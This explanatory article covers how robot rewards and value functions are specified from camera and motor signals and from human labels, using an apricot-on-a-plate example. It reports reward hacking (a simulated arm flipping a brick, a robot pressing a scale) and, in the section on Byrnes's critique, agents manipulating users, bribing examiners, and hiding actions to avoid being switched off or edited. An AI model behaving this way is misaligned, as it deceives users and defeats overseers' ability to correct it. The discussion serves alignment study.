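# Specifying Value Functions over Raw Sensor and Motor Signals through Human Labelling

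## Signals, commands, rewards and values

A robot receives numbers from its sensors and sends numbers to its motors. Its users rarely care about these numbers. They want a result in the room, such as clean dishes or a shut door. One way to connect the two is to specify a value function over the raw signals, which is a rule that turns sensor readings and motor commands into a score. Someone can write the rule by hand, or a neural network can learn it from recordings of the robot that people have labelled good or bad. The robot then learns behaviour that makes the score high. This method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. The difficulty is that the score is calculated from the signals, so it can be high even when the robot has not achieved the result people want.

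### The apricot robot

*Environmental goals*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, describes the example used from here on. A robot has to put one apricot on a plate. A video camera points at the room, and a person presses a button whenever they see an apricot on the plate. The robot receives each press as its reward. Suppose also that the robot has an arm with seven joints, and that the person may watch recordings of past attempts and attach a judgement to each, such as "success", "seven out of ten", or "this one is better than that one". Such a judgement is a human label.

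Time runs in steps. At step t the camera delivers one frame, the observation o_t. The robot responds with a motor command a_t, one number for each joint. Sutton and Barto describe a similar pick-and-place arm in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, and there the numbers might be the voltages on the motors. The arm moves, the world changes a little, and the camera delivers the next frame. The history is the sequence of all observations and motor commands so far: o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1 and so on up to the present frame. The state, s_t, is how the world actually is at step t, including the apricot's weight, the underside of the plate and whatever stands behind the camera. (Letters vary between authors. Arbital writes S for what the camera delivers and E for the world, so its S is o here.)

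Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. The robot's motors, linkages and camera therefore belong to the environment, and the agent is the program alone. Apart from the reward, it receives only the history from the room.

That history is long. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, explains that an image reaches the program as a grid of red, green and blue values. A colour frame of 224 by 224 points, small for a photograph, has 50,176 points with three values each, or 150,528 numbers. At ten frames a second, a ten-second attempt at the apricot produces 100 frames and about 15 million numbers, none of which by itself represents "apricot" or "on". The seven joints add 700 motor numbers, about one for every 21,500 from the camera.

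No one could list all the good and bad recordings either. If each value in a frame can take the usual 256 levels, the number of possible single frames has more than 362,000 digits. *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability* (2020) notes that the set of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Any function over histories therefore has to generalise from the few recordings that people have judged to all the others.

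### Reward, value and utility

A reward function scores a single step, or sometimes a whole episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. For the apricot robot, the obvious choice is a reward of 1 at the step where the apricot comes to rest on the plate and 0 at every other step. This practice rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. They allow that the framework may not usefully represent every problem of learning to decide. They also warn against rewarding intermediate steps, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game. Similarly, a robot rewarded for touching the apricot could learn to touch it repeatedly without moving it to the plate.

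Rewards arrive at different times, and the usual way to add them up gives later ones less weight:

r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 five steps away is now worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. (Sutton and Barto number the rewards differently, so their formula discounts the same reward one time fewer and gives 0.66.) The choice of γ matters a good deal for a robot that acts ten times a second. An apricot that reaches the plate in ten seconds is 100 steps away. A reward of 1 for it is now worth less than 0.00003 if γ is 0.9, and 0.37 if γ is 0.99.

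The value function gives the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from a given point on. This depends on the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses motor commands, so the value can differ even when the scene and the reward function are the same. For example, when the gripper holds the apricot above the plate, the reward is 0. The value at that moment is 0.59 if the agent will set the apricot down in five steps, about 0.30 if it will do so half the time and otherwise drop the apricot on the floor for good, and 0 if it will carry the apricot back to the fruit bowl and stop.

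In decision theory, where the term comes from, a utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome, and a rational agent maximises the expected number. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent's goal as maximising expected utility and then writes it as an expected sum of rewards, so the utility of a run there is the sum of its rewards. Other authors need a broader definition. In Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the utility function takes the entire history so far as its input. This suits a wish like "on the plate, and never on the floor along the way", which applies to a whole run and is awkward to express for a single step.

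People who talk about specifying an AI's values may mean any of these functions. Labels are usually used to specify the reward, and a learning algorithm computes the values from it. An error in the reward affects every value computed from it, and the algorithm can add errors of its own. In *The technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes considers hypothetical AI systems that learn roughly as brains do. He distinguishes the designer's intention, the reward function in the source code, and the value function that the machine learns. He calls agreement between the first two "outer alignment" and agreement between the last two "inner alignment". A robot can have either kind of alignment without the other.

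### Reward models and world models

A person cannot watch and label every attempt by a robot that practises day and night, so a reward model, a network trained on human labels, scores new recordings instead. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods that build on large pretrained networks. According to the survey, the older practice was to write a separate reward for each task by hand, for example by combining the distance to a target with a success condition that a bowl rests on the plate with the gripper open. The newer practice is to use one evaluator for many tasks, which takes in video and an instruction and returns a score.

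*FLORA* (2026), a suite of open models for robotics data, puts every outcome label on a scale from 1 to 5 before such a network trains on it. A plain failure becomes 1, a plain success becomes 5, and an attempt that somebody rated half successful becomes 3. The network receives about ten frames per second of video, up to a maximum of 64, so for a ten-second attempt at the apricot it would receive 64 frames and output one score.

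A reward model's score may not be a reward in the sense defined above. Liang and colleagues found networks called reward models that return the probability of success, the percentage of the task completed, a number that only ranks one attempt against another, or the expected total future reward, which is a value. Two of these networks can output 0.6 for the same video of the apricot robot, with one score meaning that the apricot is probably on the plate and the other that the arm is a little over halfway through the task.

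Robots that learn also tend to compress their sensor data. A representation, written z_t, is the internal code into which a trained network turns its observations, perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers in place of 150,528. A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what will happen if the agent acts in a given way, and it often makes these predictions in that code. In the designs that *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares, one network encodes each frame as z_t, learning to do so by reconstructing the frame from the code. Another predicts the next code from the current code and the action. Small networks attached to the model predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. The agent can then practise on imagined sequences, using one more network to estimate values and another to choose actions. Such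 a model may have latent variables, which are quantities it infers rather than observes. One of these could be whether there is an apricot on the plate. The networks are trained only to reconstruct and predict well, so researchers would have to investigate whether any part of the code represents this.

### Two scenes, one picture

A camera sits low at the edge of the table. In one scene, the apricot lies on the plate. In the other, it lies on the table just behind the plate, and the raised rim hides the place where it touches the wood. If the apricot's size and position are chosen carefully, the camera records the same frame in both scenes. This is partial observability, the condition in which different states of the world can produce the same observations. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives a simpler example, a robot on a grid whose positioning is so poor that it gets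 the same reading in two different squares.

A function that takes only the single frame as input must give both apricot scenes the same score, because their frames are identical. Memory may help, since three seconds earlier the arm was perhaps still in view, lowering the apricot behind the rim. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard treatment, in which the agent keeps a belief state, a probability for each state the world might be in, and updates it after every action and observation.

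Their worked example is a row of four squares with the goal on the third. The other three squares look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction, and a robot that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. The robot starts on one of the three plain squares, each with probability one third. It tries to move east and does not observe the goal. The probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares are now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It tries to move east again, still does not observe the goal, and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. A move east from the second square would usually have reached the goal, so each time the robot does not observe the goal, it is less likely to have been on that square. The robot can therefore be fairly confident that it is on the fourth square, even though every square it has observed looks the same.

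This success depends on two conditions. First, Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of how the world works, which nobody has for a kitchen. Second, the history must contain information relevant to the question. If the arm was out of view throughout and the ten-second recording looks the same whether the apricot ended up on the plate or behind it, no function of the recording can distinguish the two outcomes. A person labelling the recording can't distinguish them either, which is one way labels can mislead the robot.

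### What a function could score

A value function for the apricot robot could take any of three kinds of input. The first is the signals (the frames and motor commands), either singly or as a whole history. The second is the machine's representation of those signals, z_t, or the world model built on that representation. The third is the state of the world, s_t.

Textbook notation tends to hide whether a reward R(s, a) depends on pixels or on objects in the world, such as apricots. Murphy begins with separate letters for the observation, the agent's internal state and the state of the world, then introduces the common simplification that all three are equal and uses one letter for them. OpenAI's tutorial notes that the literature often writes s, for state, where o, for observation, would be correct. Sutton and Barto use "state" for both direct sensor readings and symbolic descriptions of the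 objects in a room. This ambiguity is harmless in a fully observed game like chess, but for a robot with one camera it leaves out the difficult step of inferring the state of the world from images.

Signals are the easiest input to supply because the program already has them, but people care about the state. According to Arbital, training on the button works as long as the button coincides with an actual apricot on the plate, which is the goal. In a simulator, a programmer can read the state from memory and score it directly. A real kitchen has no such readout, and the robot's program computes everything from signals. The robot can therefore apply a function over states only by using the signals or something it has inferred from them.

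In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proposed defining utility on an agent's learned model of its environment instead of on its observations. He noted the drawback that the designer has to write the function before the model exists, and so without knowing what it will contain.

Can people define success in terms of the robot's sensor and motor signals, either by writing a rule or by labelling recordings? What changes if the value function instead scores a representation that the robot has learned? If neither approach is good enough, what else could people give the robot so that the apricot ends up on the plate?

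## Writing success down directly in sensor readings and motor commands

In direct specification, a person writes the whole rule from signals to success, and no part of it is learned from labelled recordings. For the apricot robot, a programmer might start with colour. The plate always stands in the same spot, so it fills a known circle in the camera's frame. The rule counts the points inside that circle whose colour falls within a set range of orange. The reward is 1 if there are at least 250 such points and 0 otherwise.

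Checking for an apricot on a plate by looking for orange pixels takes a few lines of code, but an orange napkin on the plate also passes the check. The programmer can exclude the napkin by adding a condition about roundness. The apricot looks brown on camera in the evening, so the programmer also has to add a condition about brightness. A tangerine still passes both conditions, and the check fails if someone moves the plate.

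A sceptic can argue from three premises that the repairs will never end. Each premise is partly true, but none holds in every case. The first is that recordings of success form a vast and irregular set. The second is that people recognise these recordings without knowing what rule they are applying. The third is that the motor commands do not help, because the same commands succeed in one scene and fail in another. The sceptic concludes that nobody can write "apricot on the plate" as a function of the signals.

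### Pixels and apricots

A vast set of frames can still be easy to define. For example, about half of all possible frames have an average brightness above the midpoint of the scale, and one line of code defines that set.

The main difficulty is that success doesn't vary in a regular way with the numbers in the frame. If the apricot is 20 points across, it covers about 314 points, or 0.6% of the frame. Taking it off the plate changes those points and few others, while switching on a lamp changes nearly every number in the frame without moving the apricot. Two frames that show success can therefore differ much more, number by number, than a frame that shows success and one that shows failure, so a rule can't simply compare the frame with a stored picture of success.

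The set becomes more irregular as the range of scenes widens. On a packing line with constant light, a fixed plate and nothing orange except apricots, the 250-point rule might work for years, but in a kitchen it might fail within a day.

It is also true that people can't explain how they recognise an apricot. They do know a good deal about the rule, though. Most could say that the apricot has to rest on the plate, that nobody wants it squashed, and that a photograph of an apricot doesn't count. This is a rule about objects, and what they lack is a translation of it into pixels. (A network can learn the translation from labels, or the designer can try to define the goal over objects in the robot's world model. Later sections take up both.)

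Where people already measure what they care about, no translation is needed. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) relies on such measurements. Its procedure starts from a description of the task, derives measurable outcomes from the user's objectives, selects a few to reward, and has the user compare alternatives until the answers narrow down the weights. The resulting reward is a weighted sum of the selected outcomes. This helps in the common case where someone knows what matters but not how much each thing should count. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, quote a remark by Michael Littman and others about how hard it is to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. But each term in a weighted sum must be a number, so for the apricot robot someone still has to turn "on the plate" into one.

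### Where a written rule works

If the task is to return the arm to its resting position, success is easy to specify directly. A sensor in each joint measures the angle, and the rule requires all seven angles to be within one degree of their targets. Limits on force and energy are nearly as easy to specify, because the current through a motor gives a fair estimate of how hard it is pushing. A programmer can also stick a printed marker on a crate, use standard software to calculate the marker's position from the camera image, and reward the robot when that position matches a known place on the floor. In a video game, the score kept by the program can serve as the reward.

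*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which a robotic arm with a hook learned to pull a door open to a given angle. The reward combined the distance from the hook to the handle with the door's distance from the desired angle. The arm and the door started in the same position every time. Two robots that pooled their experience learned the task in about two hours.

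In each of these cases, a device or program already produces a number that tracks what the users want, because whoever built the joint sensor or the marker software did the translation in advance. The robot also has no easy way to change the number without changing the thing it measures. Both conditions are necessary. Suppose the programmer gives up on colour and puts a kitchen scale under the plate, with a reward of 1 whenever it reads between 35 and 60 grams. The reading tracks apricots well while a person is setting the table, but a robot that learns by trial and error may discover that it can get the reward by pressing on the plate with one finger.

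### The robot that flipped the brick

A hand-written reward can go wrong even when the positions of the objects are available as numbers. Popov and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three fingers, and each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The simulator supplied the bricks' positions and orientations, so the program did not have to find them in an image. Getting these measurements on a real robot would take extra equipment.

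The obvious reward was 1 at every step when one brick sat on the other, and 0 otherwise. The arm failed to learn the full task from this reward because random movements almost never produce a stack. So the team added smaller rewards for partial progress: 0.125 when the fingertips were close to the first brick, and 0.25 when that brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they assumed was possible only if the arm was holding it. The fullest version also included terms that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the first brick approached the second.

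Several drafts of this reward failed. In one, the arm flipped the brick because the team had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. A point on the underside, for example, rises when the brick turns over, even if the arm hasn't picked it up. In another, the arm did not stack the brick because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. In a third, the arm grasped the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking.

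Flipping the brick and failing to stack it are different kinds of error. Flipping the brick earned the grasping reward, so the rule was wrong. Holding on to the brick, however, is not necessarily the best behaviour under the rule. With the values above and no discounting, holding a brick in the air for the last 100 steps earns 25, while having it on top of the other brick for those steps earns 100. But a robot that lets go immediately loses 0.25 a step, and if it has never stacked anything, it has no evidence of what comes afterwards.

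Abel and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish two roles of reward. It defines the task, and it provides "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn to do it. The plain stacking reward defined the task correctly but gave the agent no useful guidance for learning it. Adding intermediate rewards can provide that guidance but can also make the reward define the wrong task.

The plain reward was enough once the team started practice attempts from points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. The trained policies stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts, all in simulation.

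That was in 2017, and reward designers now have better tools. *ROOT* (2026) presents a program that automates the revisions by trying out reward functions, examining the behaviour each one produces, and using a record of past successes and failures to choose the next change. A four-legged Unitree Go2 robot has carried out behaviour learned this way in simulation. Object manipulation is left for future work.

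The brick's failure is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through behaviour that nobody wanted. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* lists this as one of three recurring failures in reward design. The other two are redundant terms and weights that don't match people's preferences. To prevent reward hacking, it recommends rewarding only outcomes that the user has named as objectives, not intermediate behaviour such as lifting. This would have ruled out the bonus for a raised brick, but also removed the help that the bonus gave to learning.

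### Motor commands

The arm in the brick experiment receives nine velocities at each of 150 steps, or 1,350 numbers per attempt. Nobody could tell from those numbers alone whether the bricks ended up stacked. The same commands might work in one attempt, but if the first brick starts two centimetres further to the left in the next, the gripper might miss it. To judge a sequence of commands, a person has to see its effect in the room, on video or in a simulation.

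The sceptic's premise about motor commands is therefore correct for most tasks, but it only excludes rules that ignore the camera. Tasks that involve only the arm, such as waving or folding itself away, are exceptions because the scene hardly matters unless something is in the way.

People can set bounds on motor commands without seeing what the commands do. An engineer can choose a top speed for each joint, and the controller can reduce any faster command to that speed before it reaches the motor. This requires no learning by the robot. But bounds cannot identify good behaviour, since an arm that never moves satisfies all of them. They also don't prevent all harm, because a slow, gentle push can knock a glass off a table.

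A limit on an average is harder to express. Suppose the robot may use no more than 10 joules per attempt on average. A fast movement uses 12 joules and succeeds 90% of the time, and a slow one uses 8 joules and succeeds 60% of the time. Only the slow movement is within the limit, so it is the better choice. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin before each attempt and stays still on tails, using no energy. If it makes the fast movement on heads, it uses 6 joules per attempt on average. The fast movement is now the better choice, because it is within the limit and succeeds more often than the slow one.

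No sum of rewards can reproduce this reversal, because a sum that favours the slow movement will still favour it when a coin flip decides whether the robot moves at all. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the same structure and cites a proof by Csaba Szepesvári that such problems cannot in general be converted into ordinary problems with a single reward. A limit on average energy may therefore have to remain a separate constraint.

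### A task that no single-step reward can express

For some tasks, no reward that scores one moment at a time can specify success, however good the sensors are. Suppose two flatmates keep their apricots in separate deep bowls at opposite ends of a table. The robot must take an apricot from either bowl, hold it up to the camera so that someone can check it for bruises, and return it to the same bowl. The camera cannot see into the bowls, so during the inspection the frame is the same whichever bowl the apricot came from.

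A single-step reward depends only on the current frame and the current motor command. Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for taking an apricot from the left and right bowls, and let b_L and b_R be the rewards for putting it back on the left and on the right. Neither b_L nor b_R can depend on the first choice, because the reward function has no access to it. The four possible totals are a_L + b_L, a_L + b_R, a_R + b_L and a_R + b_R.

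| Taken from | Put back | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | a_L + b_L | yes |
| right | right | a_R + b_R | yes |
| left | right | a_L + b_R | no |
| right | left | a_R + b_L | no |

The two acceptable totals add up to a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable totals were higher than both unacceptable totals, their sum would be higher too. Therefore, no choice of the four numbers can rank the acceptable behaviour above the rest. Discounting doesn't help if all the trips take equally long, because it multiplies b_L and b_R by the same factor and the two sums are still equal.

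Abel and colleagues prove the general result. Their version has two situations and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each situation. Any reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. In another of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but it can be any direction.

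Tasks that no reward function can express are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small artificial environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether some reward function made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no such function. An efficient algorithm can determine whether the function exists and find it if it does, but the algorithm needs a complete model of the environment. The model must also be of the right environment, because they show that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward function works in all of them. So a programmer who doesn't know which kitchen a robot will work in may have no correct reward to write.

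Despite the impossibility, a reward function of this kind can still produce acceptable behaviour. If a_L and b_L are 1 and the other two rewards are 0, the robot uses the left bowl both times and earns 2. Someone who only wants the apricot to end up where it belongs may never notice a problem. But the reward function still gets the task wrong, because it gives the equally acceptable right-hand trip a total of 0, the lowest of the four possible trips. The error affects the robot's behaviour when a flatmate's hand is in the left bowl at the start. The robot then takes an apricot from the right bowl and drops it in the left one, because putting it back in the right bowl earns nothing.

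One extra bit of memory removes the obstacle. The bit records which bowl the robot used first, and the reward at the second step is 1 if the bowls match and 0 otherwise. Both acceptable totals are then 1 and both unacceptable totals are 0. The robot needs the same bit to choose correctly. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) also solves the problem by adding state, which it constructs with a simple procedure.

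Bowling and colleagues work out exactly how much a reward with unlimited memory can do. If a person's preferences over histories satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility, there is a utility u for every history. The reward for a step can then be the change that the step makes:

reward = u(history including this step) − u(history before this step)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so they always express the preferences. But the reward function depends on the complete history, so a machine with limited memory may be unable to compute it. A reward on single steps requires a fifth axiom, which implies that putting the same first step before two continuations can weaken a preference between them but cannot reverse it. The preferences in the two-bowl example violate this, because putting the apricot back on the left is better after one first step and worse after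 the other.

Many tasks need much less than the whole history. A reward machine keeps a small memory with a fixed number of states, and events such as "took an apricot from the left" move it from one state to another. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), a reward machine can express a reward that depends on the order of past events if a finite set of regular expressions, which are simple patterns over sequences, can describe the differences that matter. It cannot keep an unlimited count of how many times something has happened. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) suggests that tasks that require memory are more common in practice than tasks that don't, since people tend to describe a task as a series of stages.

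Keeping two separate scores would also work. The first score goes up by 1 when the robot takes from the left bowl and down by 1 when it puts back into the left bowl, and the second score does the opposite. After a matching pair both scores are 0, and after a mismatch one of them is −1, so requiring that neither score be below zero accepts exactly the right behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of single-step rewards can pick out that set. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressive power requires giving up at least one of their axioms.

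None of this makes it easier to detect the apricot in camera images. *RM-VLM* (2026) concerns reward machines built from a written task description and camera images. The events that drive these machines are yes-or-no statements about the world. For the apricot robot, one such statement would be "the gripper is holding an apricot", and someone still has to determine from the camera's frames whether it is true.

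### Rewards from measured signals

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a way to use measurements on a much larger scale. They observe that reinforcement learning's successes in games came from closed problems with precisely defined rewards, while real life offers open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. The usual remedy is human ratings, but they object that an expert often judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained on such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates.

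One proposal is to base rewards on the consequences of an agent's actions. A health assistant could use resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels, a language tutor could use exam results, and a program that designs materials could use tensile strength. People's reports of their own experience, such as whether a cake tasted good, also count.

A single measurement would not let users direct the agent towards whatever goal they have. So Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network is then adjusted according to the user's satisfaction. They describe this as two-level optimisation, with user feedback at the top and the measured signals below, and they expect a small amount of human data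 to support a large amount of autonomous learning.

For the apricot robot, the signals might be the kitchen scale's reading, the force on the gripper's fingers and the count of orange points. The network would learn from the user's reactions how to combine them. If the robot presses on the plate and the user objects, the network can learn to count the task as done only when the gripper is open and clear of the plate. This is only partly direct specification, because people choose the signals but the network learns the formula.

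Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI systems will probably learn the way Silver and Sutton describe, but denies that their plan would make such systems do what users want. If the reward depends on steps counted by a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on sleep, the agent can drug the user. If it depends on a Spanish exam in five years, the agent can bribe or threaten the examiner. Making the user's feedback part of the reward gives the agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.

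Byrnes notes that the description of the two levels is vague, and he interprets it as a system that learns how much weight to give each of, say, 100 measurements. He argues that if every possible set of weights in this "100-dimensional snake pit" leads a capable agent to dangerous behaviour, it doesn't matter how cleverly the upper level chooses among them.

Byrnes supports the word "every" with examples and an offer to find the flaw in any reward function that someone writes down, but these do not prove it. How bad the flaws are depends on what the agent can do. An arm bolted to a table cannot bribe an examiner, but it can press on a scale, and the flipped brick shows that a robot can stumble on this kind of error without foresight.

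Silver and Sutton answer in the essay itself that the reward function can change with experience, so people can often correct a bad one step by step. In their example, if an agent started to turn everything into paperclips, signs of human concern would alter its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other, but concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research. Sutton also replied to Byrnes on X, where Byrnes responded.

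Byrnes accepts that programmers can at present train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward function if they don't like the result. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for example, an agent collected points by going round in circles while on fire, and a programmer who saw this could add waypoints along the course. Byrnes expects this method to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee that its programmers may switch it off or edit it. Such an agent could hide what it is doing until they can no longer stop it.

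He considers rewards that cover only the next hour, which might remove the incentive for such plans but would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He believes a good reward function probably exists but says nobody has found it. Even a perfect one might not be enough, because an agent chooses plans using its learned value function, which can be wrong about a plan unlike any it has tried. Correcting the value function afterwards is too late if the plan was to rewrite the reward function.

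The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people will notice an error and still be able to correct it. People can usually do both with a kitchen robot, since the user sees the finger on the plate and the arm cannot prevent a change to the program. Silver and Sutton themselves say that people will have fewer opportunities to intervene with agents that act on their own over long periods. Their method of correction also relies on the user's judgment of what the agent has done, which is a human label if the user makes it by watching a recording.

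## What a human label of a recording says

Someone who watches a ten-second recording of the apricot robot can answer yes or no, give the attempt a mark, draw a curve over the video, or compare the attempt with another. Someone who watches live can also praise or scold the robot as it moves. Before a program can learn from such a response, its designer has to decide what the response measures, and often more than one answer is reasonable.

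### From a yes or no to a drawn curve

To give a success label, the person watches the attempt to the end and answers whether the apricot is on the plate. The label is one bit of information about a recording of some 15 million numbers. It covers the attempt as a whole, so a robot that fumbled for eight seconds and succeeded by luck gets the same label as one that placed the apricot cleanly. A reward model trained on such labels can supply the robot's reward when the attempt ends.

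Early in training, nearly every attempt ends with an empty plate, and after many labels of an empty plate, another adds little. Singh and colleagues (2019) therefore had the robot select frames from its own practice and ask a person whether they showed success. Their classifier judged one frame at a time. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, points out that this is a weakness because similar frames can mean different things depending on what happened before them, as with the apricot behind the rim.

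A progress score is a mark, often from 1 to 5, for how far an attempt got. If the robot lifted an apricot and then dropped it beside the plate, the attempt might get a 3. The marks put attempts in order, but the designer has to decide how much better a 5 is than a 4. Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, convert ratings to rewards with a logarithm, which narrows the gaps between high ratings. They combine this with an older method that treats the ratings as separate categories, ignoring that a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1. The combination beat the older method on six simulated tasks. But a program generated all 2,000 ratings in each run from the true reward, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people use a scale.

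In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of label on three simulated manipulation tasks: success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, and progress in five levels. They trained a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to predict one of these labels from a video, with the simulator supplying the correct labels. Robots that learned from predicted progress did nearly as well as robots that received the true success signal, and five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale. Robots that learned from predicted success or failure did much worse. One plausible reason is that a small misjudgement changes the reward by one level on a five-level scale but by its full amount on a binary one. Lee and colleagues chose five levels for their own data because people can apply them more consistently than a continuous scale.

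A reward curve gives a number for every frame. The person plays the video and draws a line that rises as the gripper closes on the apricot, falls if the apricot slips, and peaks when it rests on the plate. Cabi and colleagues (2020) called this reward sketching. One quick drawing over a ten-second attempt produces 100 values and shows where the attempt went well or badly. The heights are still arbitrary, since one person may draw the lift at 0.3 and another at 0.6. Zhang and colleagues list reward sketching among methods that represent progress as an ordering, which avoids this problem.

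The person can also mark events and leave the drawing to a program. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, had annotators mark where each stage of a task begins and ends and which frames show a mistake. Suppose the apricot task has one stage, from frame 0 to frame 100, and the apricot slips between frames 40 and 50. Progress first rises by 0.01 a frame and reaches 0.40. During the slip it falls at the same rate, to 0.30. It then has 0.70 left to climb in 50 frames, so it rises by 0.014 a frame and reaches 1 at the end. (The rule also stops it from falling below zero.)

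Making these labels requires close attention to individual frames, and useful mistakes can be scarce. Wang and colleagues collected 3,156 episodes of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, about 15.7 hours in total. They marked only 18 mistakes in the 1,953 parcel episodes but 400 in the 1,203 bottle episodes, partly because some of the bottle episodes show a robot acting on its own until an operator had to step in.

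### Choosing between two clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game. People could choose either clip, call a tie, or say they couldn't tell, in which case the program discarded the pair. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. Clips also worked better than single frames. When clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the team chose the shortest length at which this was no longer true.

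A choice reveals which clip the person likes better. To get from choices to a reward function, the program needs a model of how people choose. The standard one, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952, gives each clip a positive strength and assumes that the probability of choosing a clip is its share of the two strengths combined. Let R_A and R_B be the total rewards of clips A and B, each summed over the steps of the clip. If the strength of a clip is e raised to its total reward, then

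P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(R_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

The probability P of choosing A depends only on the difference between the total rewards, R_A − R_B. The odds of choosing A, P/(1 − P), equal e^(R_A − R_B), so the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds.

Suppose 80% of people prefer clip A, in which the gripper lowers the apricot onto the plate, to clip B, in which it knocks the apricot away. The odds are 4 to 1, so A's total reward is higher than B's by ln 4, or about 1.39. The difference would be 0 if people were evenly split and about 4.6 if 99% preferred A. These differences add, so if 80% also prefer B to a third clip, C, then A's total reward is 2.77 higher than C's, and the model predicts that 94% will prefer A to C. If only 80% did, the assumptions would be wrong for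 these clips.

The program adjusts the reward network to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. If ten people judge a pair and eight prefer A, the best fit to that pair alone is P = 0.8. In practice, most pairs get only one judgement, so the network has to generalise across similar clips.

Some features of the reward stay undetermined no matter how many choices people make. If the network adds 0.1 to the reward of every step, the totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount and every prediction stays the same, but the robot's behaviour may change. If an attempt ends when the apricot reaches the plate, the extra 0.1 a step gives the robot a reason to delay finishing. This problem could not arise in Christiano and colleagues' tasks. They had removed early endings because an ending that depends on the robot's behaviour reveals information about the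 goal.

The inferred difference in reward depends on how reliably people choose as well as on how much they care. If tired raters choose A only 60% of the time, the difference shrinks to 0.41, even though the apricot is still on the plate. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If people choose A 80% of the time, 5 of those percentage points then come from random answers and 75 from the other 90% of answers. A's share of the non-random answers is therefore 83%, which gives odds of 5 to 1 and a difference of 1.61. The same choices would produce a different reward under a different assumption about mistakes.

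People comparing video clips can judge only what they can see. The original reward functions for the simulated robots penalized large forces at the joints, and the team removed that penalty because a viewer can't see those forces in a video. Similarly, a person comparing clips of the apricot robot would give little information about the 700 motor numbers, except where a violent command makes the arm jerk.

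### A backflip from 900 choices

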